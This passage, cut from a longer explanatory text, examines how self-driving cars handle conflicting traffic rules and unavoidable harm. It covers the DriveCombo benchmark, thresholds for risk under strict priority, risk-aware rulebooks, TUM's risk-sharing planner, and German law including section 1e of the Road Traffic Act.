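Separate rules with priorities are easier to update because they follow the structure of the law. A single rule that includes its exceptions is easier to compare with what the car does. For example, an engineer who wants the car to choose the fastest lane in a traffic jam can see at once when that is allowed. Prakken suggests writing the law as separate rules with priorities and having software translate them into single rules with exceptions.

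Neither form covers exceptions that nobody has thought of. Both also work poorly for open-ended rules, such as the Dutch ban on causing danger, because nobody can list every way to break them.

### Moving a car from the UK to the US

Exceptions become more complicated when a car moves between countries. *Cross-Border Legal Adaptation of Autonomous Vehicle Design* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system to help designers adapt a British car for American states. The system builds arguments from the rules of both countries and finds where the arguments' conclusions conflict.

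Each rule has two numbers. One identifies the country, with 1 for the UK and 2 for the US. The other gives the rule's strength, with 4 for mandatory or prohibited actions, 3 for desirable, 2 for recommended and 1 for permitted. The system compares strength first. If the rules are equally strong, the designer can give priority to the destination country.

British cars must drive on the left and American cars on the right. Both rules have strength 4, and the American rule takes precedence because the car is going to the US. The UK prohibits turning at a red light, with strength 4, while the American rule only permits it, with strength 1. The British rule therefore takes precedence, and the car waits for green.

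Waiting is lawful in both countries, since Texas allows turning on red but doesn't require it. But the British ban has no legal force in Texas, and a car that never turned on red would hold up drivers who expected it to. Yu and colleagues let designers choose a different policy. "Minimal adjustment" keeps the original country's rules unless they conflict with higher-priority ones. "Maximum consistency" adopts all the rules of the country with the highest priority. "Caution first" keeps every requirement from both countries that does not conflict. If the US had the highest priority, maximum consistency would let the car turn on red.

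The example is simplified and applies one rule for turning on red to the whole United States, although the rules differ by state. A real system would need separate rules for each state and would have to read local signs, since a sign can forbid a turn that state law otherwise allows.

### Testing AI models on conflicting rules

The *DriveCombo* benchmark, whose ranking settled the earlier conflict between a police officer and a red light, appeared in March 2026. It tests AI models with about 70,000 multiple-choice questions based on the traffic rules of the US, China, the UK, Japan and Australia. Each question has four options and comes with four images from a simulated scene. The five levels increase in difficulty from single rules to conflicts between rules, such as a minimum speed of 110 km/h on an expressway and a maximum of 30 km/h when visibility is below 50 metres.

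The full ranking, which is the same for every scene, determines the correct answer to a conflict:

1. pedestrian safety
2. making way for emergency vehicles
3. instructions from officials at the scene
4. traffic lights
5. traffic signs
6. road markings
7. right of way between road users
8. defensive driving
9. emergency exceptions

The researchers tested 14 models. The best, GPT-5 pro, answered 86.9 percent of the single-rule questions correctly, but less than half of those about conflicts. Scores fell further as the number of rules in a scene increased:

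| Model | 2 rules | 3 rules | 4 rules | 5 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 pro | 44.2% | 42.2% | 37.3% | 34.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.0% | 41.2% | 36.8% | 34.3% |
| GLM-4.5V | 41.9% | 40.6% | 36.7% | 32.8% |
| Llama 3.2 (11B) | 25.7% | 17.6% | 13.3% | 8.7% |

Guessing would score 25 percent, so Llama's 8.7 percent suggests that something in the wrong options led the model to choose them. Misread images explain little of the difficulty, because replacing the images with written descriptions raised the best score on two-rule conflicts only to 47.4 percent. Training on the benchmark helped more, raising one small model's score from 35.0 to 60.2 percent with step-by-step prompting and access to the rule books. Developers have since replaced the leading models in the table with stronger ones, so these scores are weak evidence of what AI can do now.

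The answer key is a more lasting problem, because the researchers told the AI model that wrote the questions to make the higher-ranked rule correct. A high score therefore means agreement with their ranking. They cite Chinese traffic law as the basis for the ranking but apply it to all five countries. The ranking also conflicts with the Ford principles. It puts emergency vehicles above traffic lights, so the car at the red light should apparently cross the stop line for the ambulance. It puts emergency exceptions last, below road markings, whereas Principle 1 lets a car cross a line to avoid a collision.

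The difficulty is greater because the question writers were told to use borderline situations, in which it is unclear whether a rule applies, and to avoid always making the safest option correct. The second instruction makes some sense, because a model could otherwise do well by always choosing caution, and excessive caution can be illegal, as in the Google car's case. But in a borderline situation, a model might rank the rules correctly and still give the "wrong" answer because it interpreted the scene differently.

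Even an example given to the question-writing model contains a mistake. An ambulance approaches from behind, and the explanation is correct that the car should pull over, but the answer key lists maintaining speed. Three AI models checked every finished question and people checked 5 percent, so they may have caught similar mistakes.

Thirty human drivers scored above 98 percent on a sample of questions from each level, which is some evidence that the answers are not arbitrary. But that score is surprisingly high for questions designed to be ambiguous, since drivers in the *Reasonable Crowd* study often disagreed. A fairer test would take each answer from the relevant country's law and leave out conflicts that the law does not resolve.

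## Does "safety first" still work when outcomes are uncertain?

Most of the rankings described so far put people's safety first. That rule is easy to apply when it is certain which trajectories would hit someone. On a real road, every trajectory has some chance of hitting someone, and following a strict priority order then leads to strange choices.

### When any risk is too much

Suppose a car is parked outside a house and its passenger wants to go to work. The trip carries a one in ten million chance of hitting a pedestrian, and staying parked carries none. Staying parked is therefore better under the top-ranked rule, and no gain on a lower-ranked rule can make up for that, so the car never sets off.

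A car already on the road has a related problem, because two trajectories almost never carry exactly the same risk. The top rule therefore decides nearly every comparison, and the rules below it rarely have any effect. For example, the car would drive very slowly along an empty street to cut a risk from one in a billion to one in two billion.

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) point out in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* that a car has to accept some risk of collision to avoid the "freezing robot problem". Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described this problem in 2010 for robots in dense crowds. The robot predicts where each person might walk, and in a thick enough crowd those areas cover every way forward, so it stops. Predicting each person's movements more precisely doesn't solve this, because people get through crowds by making room for one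 another. Trautman and Krause therefore proposed predicting the movements of the robot and the people together. This can free a robot that had overestimated the risk, but it reduces the risk of collision without eliminating it.

Goodall describes the opposite failure, in which a car with a strict rule against hitting other vehicles is about to crash. It can brake and have a mild collision, or accelerate for a 1 percent chance of avoiding one. If the rule counts only whether a collision happens, accelerating is better, because braking makes a collision certain. The same ranking can stop a car from leaving the kerb and also make it take dangerous risks in an emergency.

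Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, shows that the difficulty affects every theory in which one kind of reason always outweighs another. Such a theory has to specify how likely a violation must be before the rule applies. A rule that applies whenever there is any chance of a violation forbids almost everything. If the violation must be certain, the rule almost never applies, and a car could take a 99 percent risk of hitting someone if that would save its passenger enough time. The only other option is to set a threshold between these extremes.

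### Adding up acceptable risks

With a threshold, the planner treats every trajectory below a set level of risk as acceptable under the top rule and uses the lower rules to choose among them. Societies already do something similar. Geisslinger and colleagues note that in setting speed limits in towns, societies implicitly weigh some risk against the flow of traffic.

In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Jackson and Smith (2006) object that a threshold can permit two acts separately but forbid doing both. In their example, as Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) summarise it in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, a skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people. Nobody is sure whether the skier means to do it, and the only way to save the ten is to shoot the skier.

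Suppose killing someone is forbidden whenever the chance that they are innocent is above 10 percent. This skier has a 9 percent chance of being innocent, so a rescuer may shoot. If a second skier, also with a 9 percent chance of being innocent, threatens another ten people, the rescuer may shoot that one too. But the chance that at least one of the two is innocent is about 17 percent, so the rescuer may not shoot both.

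This breaks a principle that Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong", which says that if you may do each of two things whether or not you do the other, you may do both. The principle doesn't apply when, for example, a bomb disposal officer can defuse a bomb by cutting either of two wires but would set it off by cutting both, because cutting one wire is fine only if the other stays intact.

A car makes thousands of such choices. Suppose its threshold allows a 0.1 percent risk of harming someone in each manoeuvre, and the risks are independent. The chance of at least one harm over n manoeuvres is:

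*1 − 0.999ⁿ*

This chance is about 0.2 percent after two manoeuvres, which is already over the threshold, and about 63 percent after 1,000. A stricter threshold only delays the problem. At one in a billion per manoeuvre, the chance reaches 63 percent after a billion manoeuvres. A fleet that has driven 200 million miles will have made that many if it averaged five per mile.

One reply is to apply the threshold to the whole sequence of acts. Huemer objects that however high a country sets its standard of proof, a court system that hears millions of cases will almost certainly punish an innocent person, so this reply would forbid nearly any court system. It is also unclear whose acts belong to the sequence. If the sequence covered only one car's acts, a car that had made a risky merge in the morning would have to drive more cautiously in the afternoon. If it covered the whole fleet's acts, a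 risky merge in Phoenix would restrict a car in San Francisco.

Aboodi and colleagues reply that the threshold should depend on what each individual is entitled to object to. If 1,000 manoeuvres expose 1,000 different people to a 0.1 percent risk each, nobody faces more than 0.1 percent, and no individual can object to the high chance that somebody gets hurt. This works well for strangers whom a car passes once, but less well for someone who lives on its route. A person who faces a 0.1 percent risk every day has about a 31 percent chance of being hit within a year, so the limit would have to cover that person's total exposure.

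Huemer mainly objects that limits of this kind ignore how many people are in danger. In his example, such a limit permits a soldier to let a computer pick one of ten cities to destroy, because no resident faces more than a 10 percent risk. Similarly, a car with a limit of 1 percent per person could not take a 1.1 percent risk of hitting a lone pedestrian, but it could drive into a crowd of 200 and be certain to hit one of them, because each would face only a 0.5 percent risk. A limit on individual risk therefore needs to be combined with a limit on total harm.

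Philosophers still disagree about whether a strict order of priority can work when outcomes are uncertain. Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Moral priorities under risk*, argues that it can give satisfactory guidance if its defenders use tools from decision theory that they have overlooked. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, discusses theories that ignore small chances and lists as one difficulty that the ignored chances add up. Huemer would give up strict priority. If certainly breaking a rule has a large but finite weight W, a probability p of breaking it has weight p × W, and risks then add up without paradox.

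The objection shows that a risk threshold per manoeuvre cannot be the basic moral standard, but engineers can still find one useful. A regulator could decide how much harm a fleet may cause in a year and calculate the threshold from that. To keep the total risk over 1,000 manoeuvres at 0.1 percent, the limit for each would be about one in a million.

### Goodall's case for risk management

Goodall wants to treat the whole subject roughly as Huemer does, using risk management. This standard method for hazards such as floods and radiation involves multiplying how bad each outcome would be by how likely it is, then comparing the totals. Goodall takes an example from a Google patent. A car has stopped behind a large truck that hides the traffic light. Moving into the left lane would let the car see the light but carries a small chance of hitting a vehicle in its blind spot. If the truck has broken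 down, a car that accepted no added risk could wait indefinitely. A car using risk management would weigh the small chance of a crash against the value of seeing the light.

To weigh safety against travel time, someone has to put injuries and delays on one scale. Goodall cites values that the US Department of Transportation recommended in 2015, which were $9.4 million for preventing a death and $13.30 for an hour of one person's time. On those figures, a one in a million chance of killing someone is valued at $9.40, about the same as 42 minutes of one traveller's time. Letting a car set off at all means accepting some exchange rate between risk and time, though many people will dislike seeing it written down.

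The method always recommends an action, even when the car's rules conflict. Investigators can trace the calculation after a crash and see which probability or harm estimate was wrong. The method also covers ordinary driving decisions, such as how much room to leave a pedestrian, where small risks repeated over millions of miles add up to injuries.

Goodall admits that a lower total risk can hide unfairness. Suppose a car is driving between a truck on its left and a small car on its right. Moving slightly towards the small car lowers the total risk, because a crash with the truck would be worse. Over millions of miles, though, people in small cars would have slightly more crashes and truck drivers slightly fewer, without either group being asked. If small cars are cheaper, the extra crashes may fall mostly on poorer people.

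Goodall also doubts that the cost of a risk should rise in proportion to its probability. Transport departments use the $9.4 million figure to plan safety improvements that will save unidentified people. Nobody uses it to decide whether to rescue trapped miners, and it is not a price for killing someone. He suggests making the value of a life rise steeply as death becomes more likely. This would restore part of what the strict order was meant to protect, but multiplying each probability by a fixed value and adding the results would no longer be enough.

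### Four ways to measure an uncertain violation

Average harm is only one way to summarise an uncertain outcome. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, published in March 2026 by the computer scientist Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn, keeps the ranking of rules but lets designers choose how to measure the risk of breaking each one. In the paper's example, which uses the four rules from the first section, a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) with a group of pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead.

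The pedestrians will probably stay where they are. There is a 0.1 percent chance that one enters the road whatever the car does, perhaps by tripping. There is a further 0.9 percent chance that someone will cross if the car slows at all, taking this as a sign that it is giving way, and another 1 percent chance that someone will cross only if it brakes harder than 3 m/s². The car has four options:

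| Option | Chance that someone enters the road | Squared impact speed if they do | Violations of lower rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 0.1% | 225 | none |
| Slow gently, at 1 m/s² | 1% | 175 | traffic flow 1.77 |
| Stop hard, at 4.5 m/s² | 2% | 0 | traffic flow 15, comfort 12.25 |
| Hold speed and move 1 m sideways | 0.1% | 0 | lane keeping 1 |

Hitting pedestrians ranks first and lane keeping second. Traffic flow and comfort come below them, unranked against each other. Wongpiromsarn discusses four measures of risk:

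- The expected value is the average violation, with each outcome weighted by its probability.
- The worst case is the largest violation that could happen, however unlikely it is.
- Value at risk (VaR) at 99 percent is the smallest number that the violation has at least a 99 percent chance of not exceeding.
- Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at 99 percent is, roughly, the average violation over the worst 1 percent of outcomes.

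In symbols, the value at risk of an uncertain violation f at level α is *min {d : P(f ≤ d) ≥ α}*. It marks where the worst outcomes begin but ignores how bad they get. Conditional value at risk takes that into account. For the rule against hitting pedestrians, the measures come out as follows:

| Option | Expected value | Worst case | VaR, 99.9% | CVaR, 99% | CVaR, 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
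| Hold speed | 0.225 | 225 | 0 | 22.5 | 225 |
| Slow gently | 1.75 | 175 | 175 | 175 | 175 |
| Stop hard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move sideways | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Slowing gently has an expected violation nearly eight times that of holding speed, although it looks more cautious. It reduces the squared impact speed by only 22 percent but makes someone ten times as likely to enter the road. Slowing would be better on average only if it raised the chance of someone entering the road from 0.1 percent to less than about 0.13 percent.

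The example probably exaggerates this effect. It assumes that the car keeps braking gently after a pedestrian steps out, whereas a real car would replan within a fraction of a second and brake hard. The probabilities are also illustrative. But the general point is sound, because a planner that assumes pedestrians move independently of the car cannot account for the signal that slowing down sends them.

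### How the threshold changes the winner

Each rule in a risk-aware rulebook also has an acceptable level of risk. If ρ is the measured risk and γ is the acceptable level, the violation score becomes:

*max (ρ − γ, 0)*

Any trajectory within the acceptable level scores zero, and the usual comparison of ranked rules then applies. Each of the four options wins under some combination of measure and threshold:

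| Measure for hitting pedestrians | Acceptable level | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| VaR, 99.9% | 0 | Hold speed |
| Expected value | 0 | Stop hard |
| Expected value | 0.3 | Hold speed |
| Worst case | 200 | Slow gently |
| Worst case | 0, with 1 m of lane deviation also acceptable | Move sideways |

Wongpiromsarn is mathematically right that no trajectory is best in general, but some of these settings are much easier to defend than others. Gentle slowing ranks first only if designers accept hitting a pedestrian at about 48 km/h and reject hitting one at 54 km/h, which is hard to justify when either could kill. Stopping hard ranks above moving sideways only because the ranking doesn't allow the car to leave its lane by a metre to avoid a full stop, though most drivers would move over if the road was clear.

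The four rules also leave out other vehicles. A hard stop could cause a rear-end crash, and moving over is dangerous if a vehicle is coming the other way. Wongpiromsarn says a real crash in Romania motivated the example, in which a Tesla steered around someone who had fallen in its path, entered the opposite lane and hit an oncoming car.

Value at risk has a more serious weakness. At 99.9 percent, it gives holding speed a score of zero, so it allows a 0.1 percent chance of a collision. A car that passed 1,000 such groups at full speed would comply every time but have about a 63 percent chance of hitting at least one person, as Jackson and Smith's objection predicts. The score would also stay at zero if the impact were twice as fast.

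Thresholds can also keep the rulebook from favouring a safer action, even when that action breaks no rule. If an expected violation of 0.3 and a metre of lane deviation are both acceptable, holding speed and moving sideways both score zero on every rule. The rulebook then ranks them equally, even though moving sideways removes the danger to the pedestrians. Designers could fix this by adding a rule at the bottom that ranks actions by their remaining risk. Like any rule added below the existing ones, it could break ties without reversing earlier decisions.

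The choice of measure matters just as much in the two-pedestrian case. If A has a 60 percent chance of jumping clear, a car that compares expected scores stays in its lane, as calculated earlier. A car that compares worst cases swerves into B, because in the worst case A doesn't jump. Conditional value at risk at 90 percent gives the same answer as the worst case, because if the car stays in its lane, A is hit in all of the worst 10 percent of outcomes. Two developers who agree on all the rules, ranks and probabilities could therefore still program their cars to hit different people if they choose different measures.

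Wongpiromsarn proves that if another trajectory beats the chosen one on some rule, it must have some chance of doing worse on another rule that doesn't rank lower. A developer can therefore always point to a rule that explains the choice, but whether the explanation is good depends on the measure and the threshold.

### From comparing plans to finding one

The March paper compares trajectories that someone has already listed, but a planner has to find them. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, published in September 2026, provides a search method that can stop at any time. The method assumes a known limit on how quickly risk can change as the manoeuvre changes. So if one way of merging is far too risky, very similar ways must also be too risky, and the software can discard them all after testing only one.

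The search takes the rules in order of rank. For each one, the software divides the remaining manoeuvres into groups, discards groups that cannot contain the best one, and splits the others to examine them more closely. Once the risk on a rule is acceptable, it stops trying to reduce that risk and moves on to the next rule. When time runs out, it returns the best plan it has found, along with a limit on how far that plan could fall short on each rule.

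In a simulated highway merge, a car travelling at 15 m/s has five seconds to move into a gap between two vehicles. Avoiding collisions ranks first, followed by not forcing the rear vehicle to brake hard, keeping a three-second gap, and keeping the ride comfortable. The software tests each plan against 200 versions of how the other drivers might behave. Across these versions, about 10 percent of rear drivers and 30 percent of front drivers don't respond at all. The software scores each plan on the first three rules by conditional value at risk.

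The starting plan made the rear vehicle brake 0.28 m/s² harder than the acceptable level and exceeded the comfort limit by 0.60. The final plan met the first three rules but still exceeded the comfort limit by 0.40. The software found the final plan within 22 milliseconds, under the 50-millisecond budget that would allow 20 plans a second.

That time doesn't include simulating other drivers. The search requested about 370 risk evaluations, so a single plan could require up to 74,000 simulated merges at 200 per evaluation. Wongpiromsarn notes that a neural network usually replaces these simulations in practice. But the guarantee doesn't yet cover errors in the network's estimates or errors from using only 200 samples, and the paper lists both as open problems.

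The test's collision rule limits the average overlap between simulated vehicles to 1.5 centimetres over the worst 5 percent of cases. That is ten cases out of 200, so a plan could pass even if the vehicles overlapped by 15 centimetres in one of them, which would be a real crash. The starting plan already met this rule, so the experiment is better evidence about smooth merging than about emergencies.

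### Who should bear the risk?

These measures summarise how badly a car might break a rule, but they don't address Goodall's worry about the small car and the truck. At the Technical University of Munich (TUM), Geisslinger and colleagues designed a planner that accounts for how risk is distributed among road users. Their paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023, and TUM presented the planner as the first ethical algorithm to share out risk fairly instead of making either/or choices (TUM, 2023).

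The planner defines the risk to each road user as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. It estimates harm from how abruptly the collision would change the person's speed, using American crash data on serious injuries. For road user A in a collision with B, the change in speed is:

*Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)*

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the directions of travel. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a stationary 75-kilogram pedestrian at 32 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 30 km/h and the car's by about 1.5 km/h. The model excludes age and sex, but it treats people inside vehicles differently from pedestrians and cyclists.

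The planner generates many trajectories and sorts them into levels of validity. It uses a trajectory that exceeds the maximum acceptable risk only when nothing better is available. For example, it will stay behind cyclists if overtaking them is too risky. If no trajectory is valid, the planner ignores comfort and travel time and considers only risk. This avoids the fault in Xiao and colleagues' method, which could limit braking for the sake of comfort when a collision was already certain.

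Within the best available level, the planner adds up a cost for risk:

*J = w_B × average risk + w_E × inequality + w_M × (greatest harm)ᵏ − w_B × responsibility*

The w terms are weights. Average risk covers all road users, and inequality is the average difference in risk between pairs of them. The greatest harm is the worst injury that any possible collision would cause, whatever its probability. The exponent k, which is at least 1, shrinks this term. The last term reduces how much the risk to someone responsible for the danger, such as a pedestrian who breaks a traffic rule, counts in the average, but never removes it entirely. Motor vehicles always carry a little responsibility because their mass makes them dangerous.

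The researchers compared this planner with a "selfish" one that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. They ran all three in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and some built to be dangerous. Most risks were close to zero, so they looked at the 100 highest values for each group of road users. Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical one left the car with about the same risk but exposed others to much less, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Their risk fell by more than the car's rose, though they still bore more risk than people in vehicles.

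The simulated crashes were less conclusive. Total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, which the researchers attribute partly to the small number of crashes and partly to errors in the risk model. The other road users also followed fixed paths regardless of what the car did, so the simulation could not reproduce the effect in Wongpiromsarn's example, where slowing down encourages people to cross. The researchers left the responsibility term out of the test for the same reason.

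The formula can lead the planner to make one person worse off and nobody better off. Suppose a cyclist faces a risk of 0.01 and the car's passenger faces none. The average is 0.005 and the inequality is 0.01, for a total of 0.015 with equal weights. If the planner could raise the passenger's risk to 0.01 without helping the cyclist, the average would be 0.01 and the inequality zero, for a lower total of 0.01. The planner would choose this option as long as the greatest harm stayed the same. Philosophers call this problem the levelling-down objection to equality. Limiting the highest individual risk would protect the cyclist without favouring needless risk to the passenger.

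The greatest-harm term ignores probability, so it has a similar problem to strict priority. With two road users and k set to 1, a one in a million chance of a harm of 0.9 to one of them scores about 0.9, while a 10 percent chance of a harm of 0.5 scores 0.575. The planner prefers the lower score, so it would choose the second option, which is far more likely to injure someone. Setting k to 10 lowers the scores to about 0.35 and 0.08, but the planner would still choose the second option.

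Sharing out risk also does not remove the either/or choice in the two-pedestrian case. Suppose the harm is 0.3 if the car hits A and 0.2 if it hits B, and the passenger's risk is negligible. With equal weights and k set to 1, braking in lane scores 0.6 and swerving scores 0.4. The car picks the lower score and swerves into B. Accounting for responsibility can lower the braking score by at most A's share of the average, which is 0.1, so the car would swerve even if A had run out against a red light. The formula has no term for B's complaint that they had been safe.

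Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights only as an example. They think the weights and the maximum acceptable risk should come from a social consensus, and they suggest that countries, cultures or even individuals might want different settings. Leaving the settings to individuals would be a mistake, since people tend to want their own cars to protect them first, which would shift risk onto pedestrians who had no say.

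*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) builds on this work with a planner that can switch between minimising risk for different road users. In the two-pedestrian case, the car would swerve to minimise A's risk but stay in its lane to minimise B's. To minimise their combined risk, it would swerve, because the impact with B is slower.

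## What does the law say about harm that cannot be avoided?

If a planner's settings determine whether it swerves or stays in its lane, someone has to choose those settings, and the law limits that choice. Germany has dealt with the problem most directly. An expert commission wrote ethical rules for it in 2017, parliament turned some of them into a technical requirement in 2021, and German criminal law already had a doctrine about conflicting duties. British, American and UN rules are mostly about whether a car drives safely overall.

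### The German Ethics Commission

The German transport minister appointed the commission in 2016. Its 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a bishop and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it. The transport ministry, BMVI, published their 20 rules in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). Four of them deal with unavoidable harm:

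- **Rule 5:** Designers should prevent dilemmas from arising, for example with better sensors and brakes, defensive driving, or limits on where the car operates.
- **Rule 7:** Protecting human life comes first. The car must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to a person.
- **Rule 8:** A genuine dilemma, such as a choice between one life and another, depends on the particular situation. Nobody can standardise such decisions or program an answer that is beyond ethical question.
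- **Rule 9:** The car may not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition, and may not "offset" victims against one another. Programming that generally reduces the number of injuries "may be justifiable". People involved in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice people who are not.

Rule 7 gives people strict priority over property, and the commission knew that following it could still lead to people being hurt. Damage to property could injure people too, for example if a road tanker spilled oil or a large city's power grid collapsed. The members adopted the rule anyway because engineers could implement it with existing technology and it would do the most good in most cases.

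### Do the commission's rules conflict with one another?

Engineers cannot follow Rule 8 by leaving dilemmas out of the software, because the car's other penalties and limits would then determine what it does about A and B.

The commission's reason for the rule is more convincing. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may decide from the circumstances that the driver was not to blame. BMVI points out that such a judgement, made afterwards about one person, does not translate into a general instruction for software. That is true, but engineers still need an instruction. The commission suggested that an independent public agency study accidents and collect the lessons.

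Rule 9 forbids offsetting victims against one another but allows programming that reduces their number. The commission reconciles the two by pointing out that when engineers write the software, nobody knows who will be hurt. Programming that lowers the risk to every road user equally is therefore in everyone's interest, including the people it later injures. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance.

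Suppose a car can either hit five people in the road or mount the pavement and hit one. If each of the six people were equally likely to be in any of the six places, staying on course would give each a five in six chance of injury, and turning would give each a one in six chance. A policy of turning would then lower everyone's risk equally and pass the commission's test. But in practice people are not equally likely to be in each place. Someone who walks alone and keeps to the pavement gains little from the policy and bears more of its risk. Almost no policy lowers everyone's risk by exactly the same amount, so a strict reading of the test would forbid nearly all of them, while a loose reading would allow the offsetting that Rule 9 prohibits.

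The commission did not accept that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It was less sure about cases in which several people are already in imminent danger and the only question is how many can survive. Minimizing deaths seemed reasonable in those cases, but the members could not agree and recommended further study.

The rules also conflict over passengers. In the commission's example, a car on a hillside road can avoid hitting several children only by driving over a cliff. The commission holds that the person in the car has no duty to die for others. But Rule 9 seems to forbid sacrificing the children, if they count as uninvolved, because the person in the car helped create the traffic risk. The car would have to violate one principle or the other, and the commission does not rank them.

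How Rule 9 applies to the two-pedestrian case depends on who counts as involved. If A is involved because A is already in the car's path, the car must not sacrifice B. But the rule refers to people involved in creating "mobility risks", which fits people in vehicles better than pedestrians. On that reading, neither A nor B is involved, and the rule does not determine which of them the car should spare.

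### The Aviation Security Act judgment

The ban on offsetting lives follows a 2006 decision of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. The court struck down a law, passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, that let the air force shoot down an aircraft if that was the only way to stop someone from using it to kill people.

The court held that shooting down a plane carrying innocent passengers and crew would treat them as mere objects in order to save others. This would violate their right to life and the guarantee of human dignity in Article 1 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law. The government could not justify the shooting by arguing that the people on board would soon die anyway, because the constitution protects a life however short it is likely to be. The judges also doubted that anyone on the ground could be certain what was happening on board. They saw no violation of dignity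 if only the attackers were on the plane, since the attackers had created the danger.

The judgment limits what the state may do, so it doesn't directly govern how manufacturers program cars. But it would be a serious obstacle to any German law that required cars to kill one person to save five. The court expressly left open how criminal law should treat someone who shot down a plane anyway.

BMVI argues that programming to reduce injuries is different because the victims are unknown when engineers write the software. That cannot be the whole difference, because when parliament passed the aviation law, nobody knew which passengers might be killed under it either.

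A better distinction is that the aviation law shifted risk from people on the ground to people in planes, which gave frequent flyers good reason to object. By contrast, almost everyone is sometimes a pedestrian and could be either A or B. Using force against a plane also required a new decision about the particular people on board, while a car's software involves no new moral decision, although the car does detect B before it turns.

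### What section 1e requires

In 2021 the German parliament amended the Road Traffic Act to allow driverless vehicles in regular service. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, was meant to take these vehicles beyond testing, at first within approved operating areas. The Bundestag's research service (2026) describes Germany as an international pioneer in the field.

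Section 1e of the act requires the car to have an accident-avoidance system that does three things:

1. It aims to avoid and reduce harm.
2. If it cannot avoid harming one of several different legal interests, it takes their importance into account and gives human life the highest priority.
3. If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it applies "keine weitere Gewichtung anhand persönlicher Merkmale" (no further weighting based on personal characteristics).

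Section 1e makes Rule 7 and the first part of Rule 9 conditions for approving a car. Parliament left out the ban on offsetting victims against one another, the permission to reduce the number of injuries, and the protection of uninvolved people. The number of people is not a personal characteristic, so section 1e gives no clear rule for a car that must endanger either five people or one.

The section doesn't settle the two-pedestrian case either. Its second requirement covers different interests, such as life and property, but A and B both have the same interest in not being hurt. The first requirement seems to favour swerving, because the slower impact does less harm. However, a requirement to build a system that reduces harm does not clearly permit injuring B, and criminal law still applies to the people who built the system.

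The section also sets no threshold for risk, so it has the same problem as any strict priority order under uncertainty. Read literally, it would require the car to break three people's legs rather than take a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone, which Parliament probably didn't intend.

Section 1e handles milder conflicts differently. If the car could continue its trip only by breaking traffic law, it must put itself into a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stopped state. It then suggests a manoeuvre to a human technical supervisor, who decides whether to allow it.

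### Colliding duties in German criminal law

Criminal lawyers in Germany have long discussed people who cannot fulfil all their duties. Their answer depends on whether each duty requires the person to act or to refrain from acting:

| Duties in conflict | Example | Usual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two duties to act | A father can pull only one of his two drowning children from a lake | He must save one, and may choose which |
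| A duty to act and a duty not to harm | A surgeon could save five patients by killing a visitor | The duty not to harm normally prevails |
| Two duties not to harm | A driver going the wrong way on a motorway endangers others by driving on, stopping or turning | Disputed |

When a person has two duties to act but can fulfil only one, they must fulfil the more important one. If the duties are equally important, fulfilling either is lawful. This matches the "one or the other" view of moral dilemmas. A father who could save only one of two children would break the law if he dithered, like Winfield and colleagues' robot, and saved neither.

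The second answer follows largely from section 34 of the German Criminal Code, on necessity. It allows someone to harm another person's interests to avert a danger only if the interest protected substantially outweighs the one harmed and the means are appropriate. German law treats every life as equal and doesn't add lives together, so killing one person to save five fails this test. A lesser harm, such as knocking someone over and bruising them to save another person's life, could well be lawful.

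In the two-pedestrian case, the legal answer depends on how a court classifies braking in lane. If braking in lane counts as failing to rescue A, the car has a duty to act towards A and a duty not to harm B. Swerving would then be lawful only if A's injury at 32 km/h would be substantially worse than B's at 24 km/h. That would be hard to show, so the car should stay in its lane.

But if the car is like Foot's tram driver, it has a duty not to harm either person, which puts the case in the disputed third row. Some lawyers argue that the law cannot forbid every option a person has, so at least one must be lawful, and the less harmful one is the obvious candidate. Others would treat every option as unlawful and then ask whether the driver was to blame. The first approach is more useful to an engineer, who has to know in advance what the car may do.

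In 1951, before the trolley problem appeared in the English-speaking world, the German criminal lawyer Hans Welzel described a similar case. A runaway goods wagon is heading for a crowded passenger train, and a railway official diverts it onto a siding, where it kills three workers. The common German view is that the official acts unlawfully, since the workers were not otherwise in danger, but that a court might excuse such a terrible choice. Developers of self-driving cars differ from the official, who is a bystander, because their own vehicle creates the danger.

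### Does it matter that engineers decide in advance?

Courts are much less likely to excuse a decision that was programmed in advance. They can be lenient with a driver who had half a second to react, but engineers have months and can consult lawyers. In addition, the Criminal Code's main excuse for unlawful acts in an emergency covers only people who act to save themselves, a relative or someone close to them, so it does not cover an engineer whose software kills one stranger to save another. Leniency for the railway official would therefore be a poor basis for designing a car's software.

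It might also change the duties themselves. When engineers write the software, they have a duty to limit the risk to everyone who might meet the car, rather than to rescue a particular A or leave a particular B alone. If swerving leads to milder injuries overall, that duty seems to favour it, and so does the commission's argument about equal risks.

This argument needs a limit. No court would let a hospital occasionally kill a visitor for organs, even if the policy lowered everyone's overall risk of death. The argument is stronger for the car, which will injure someone whichever path it takes.

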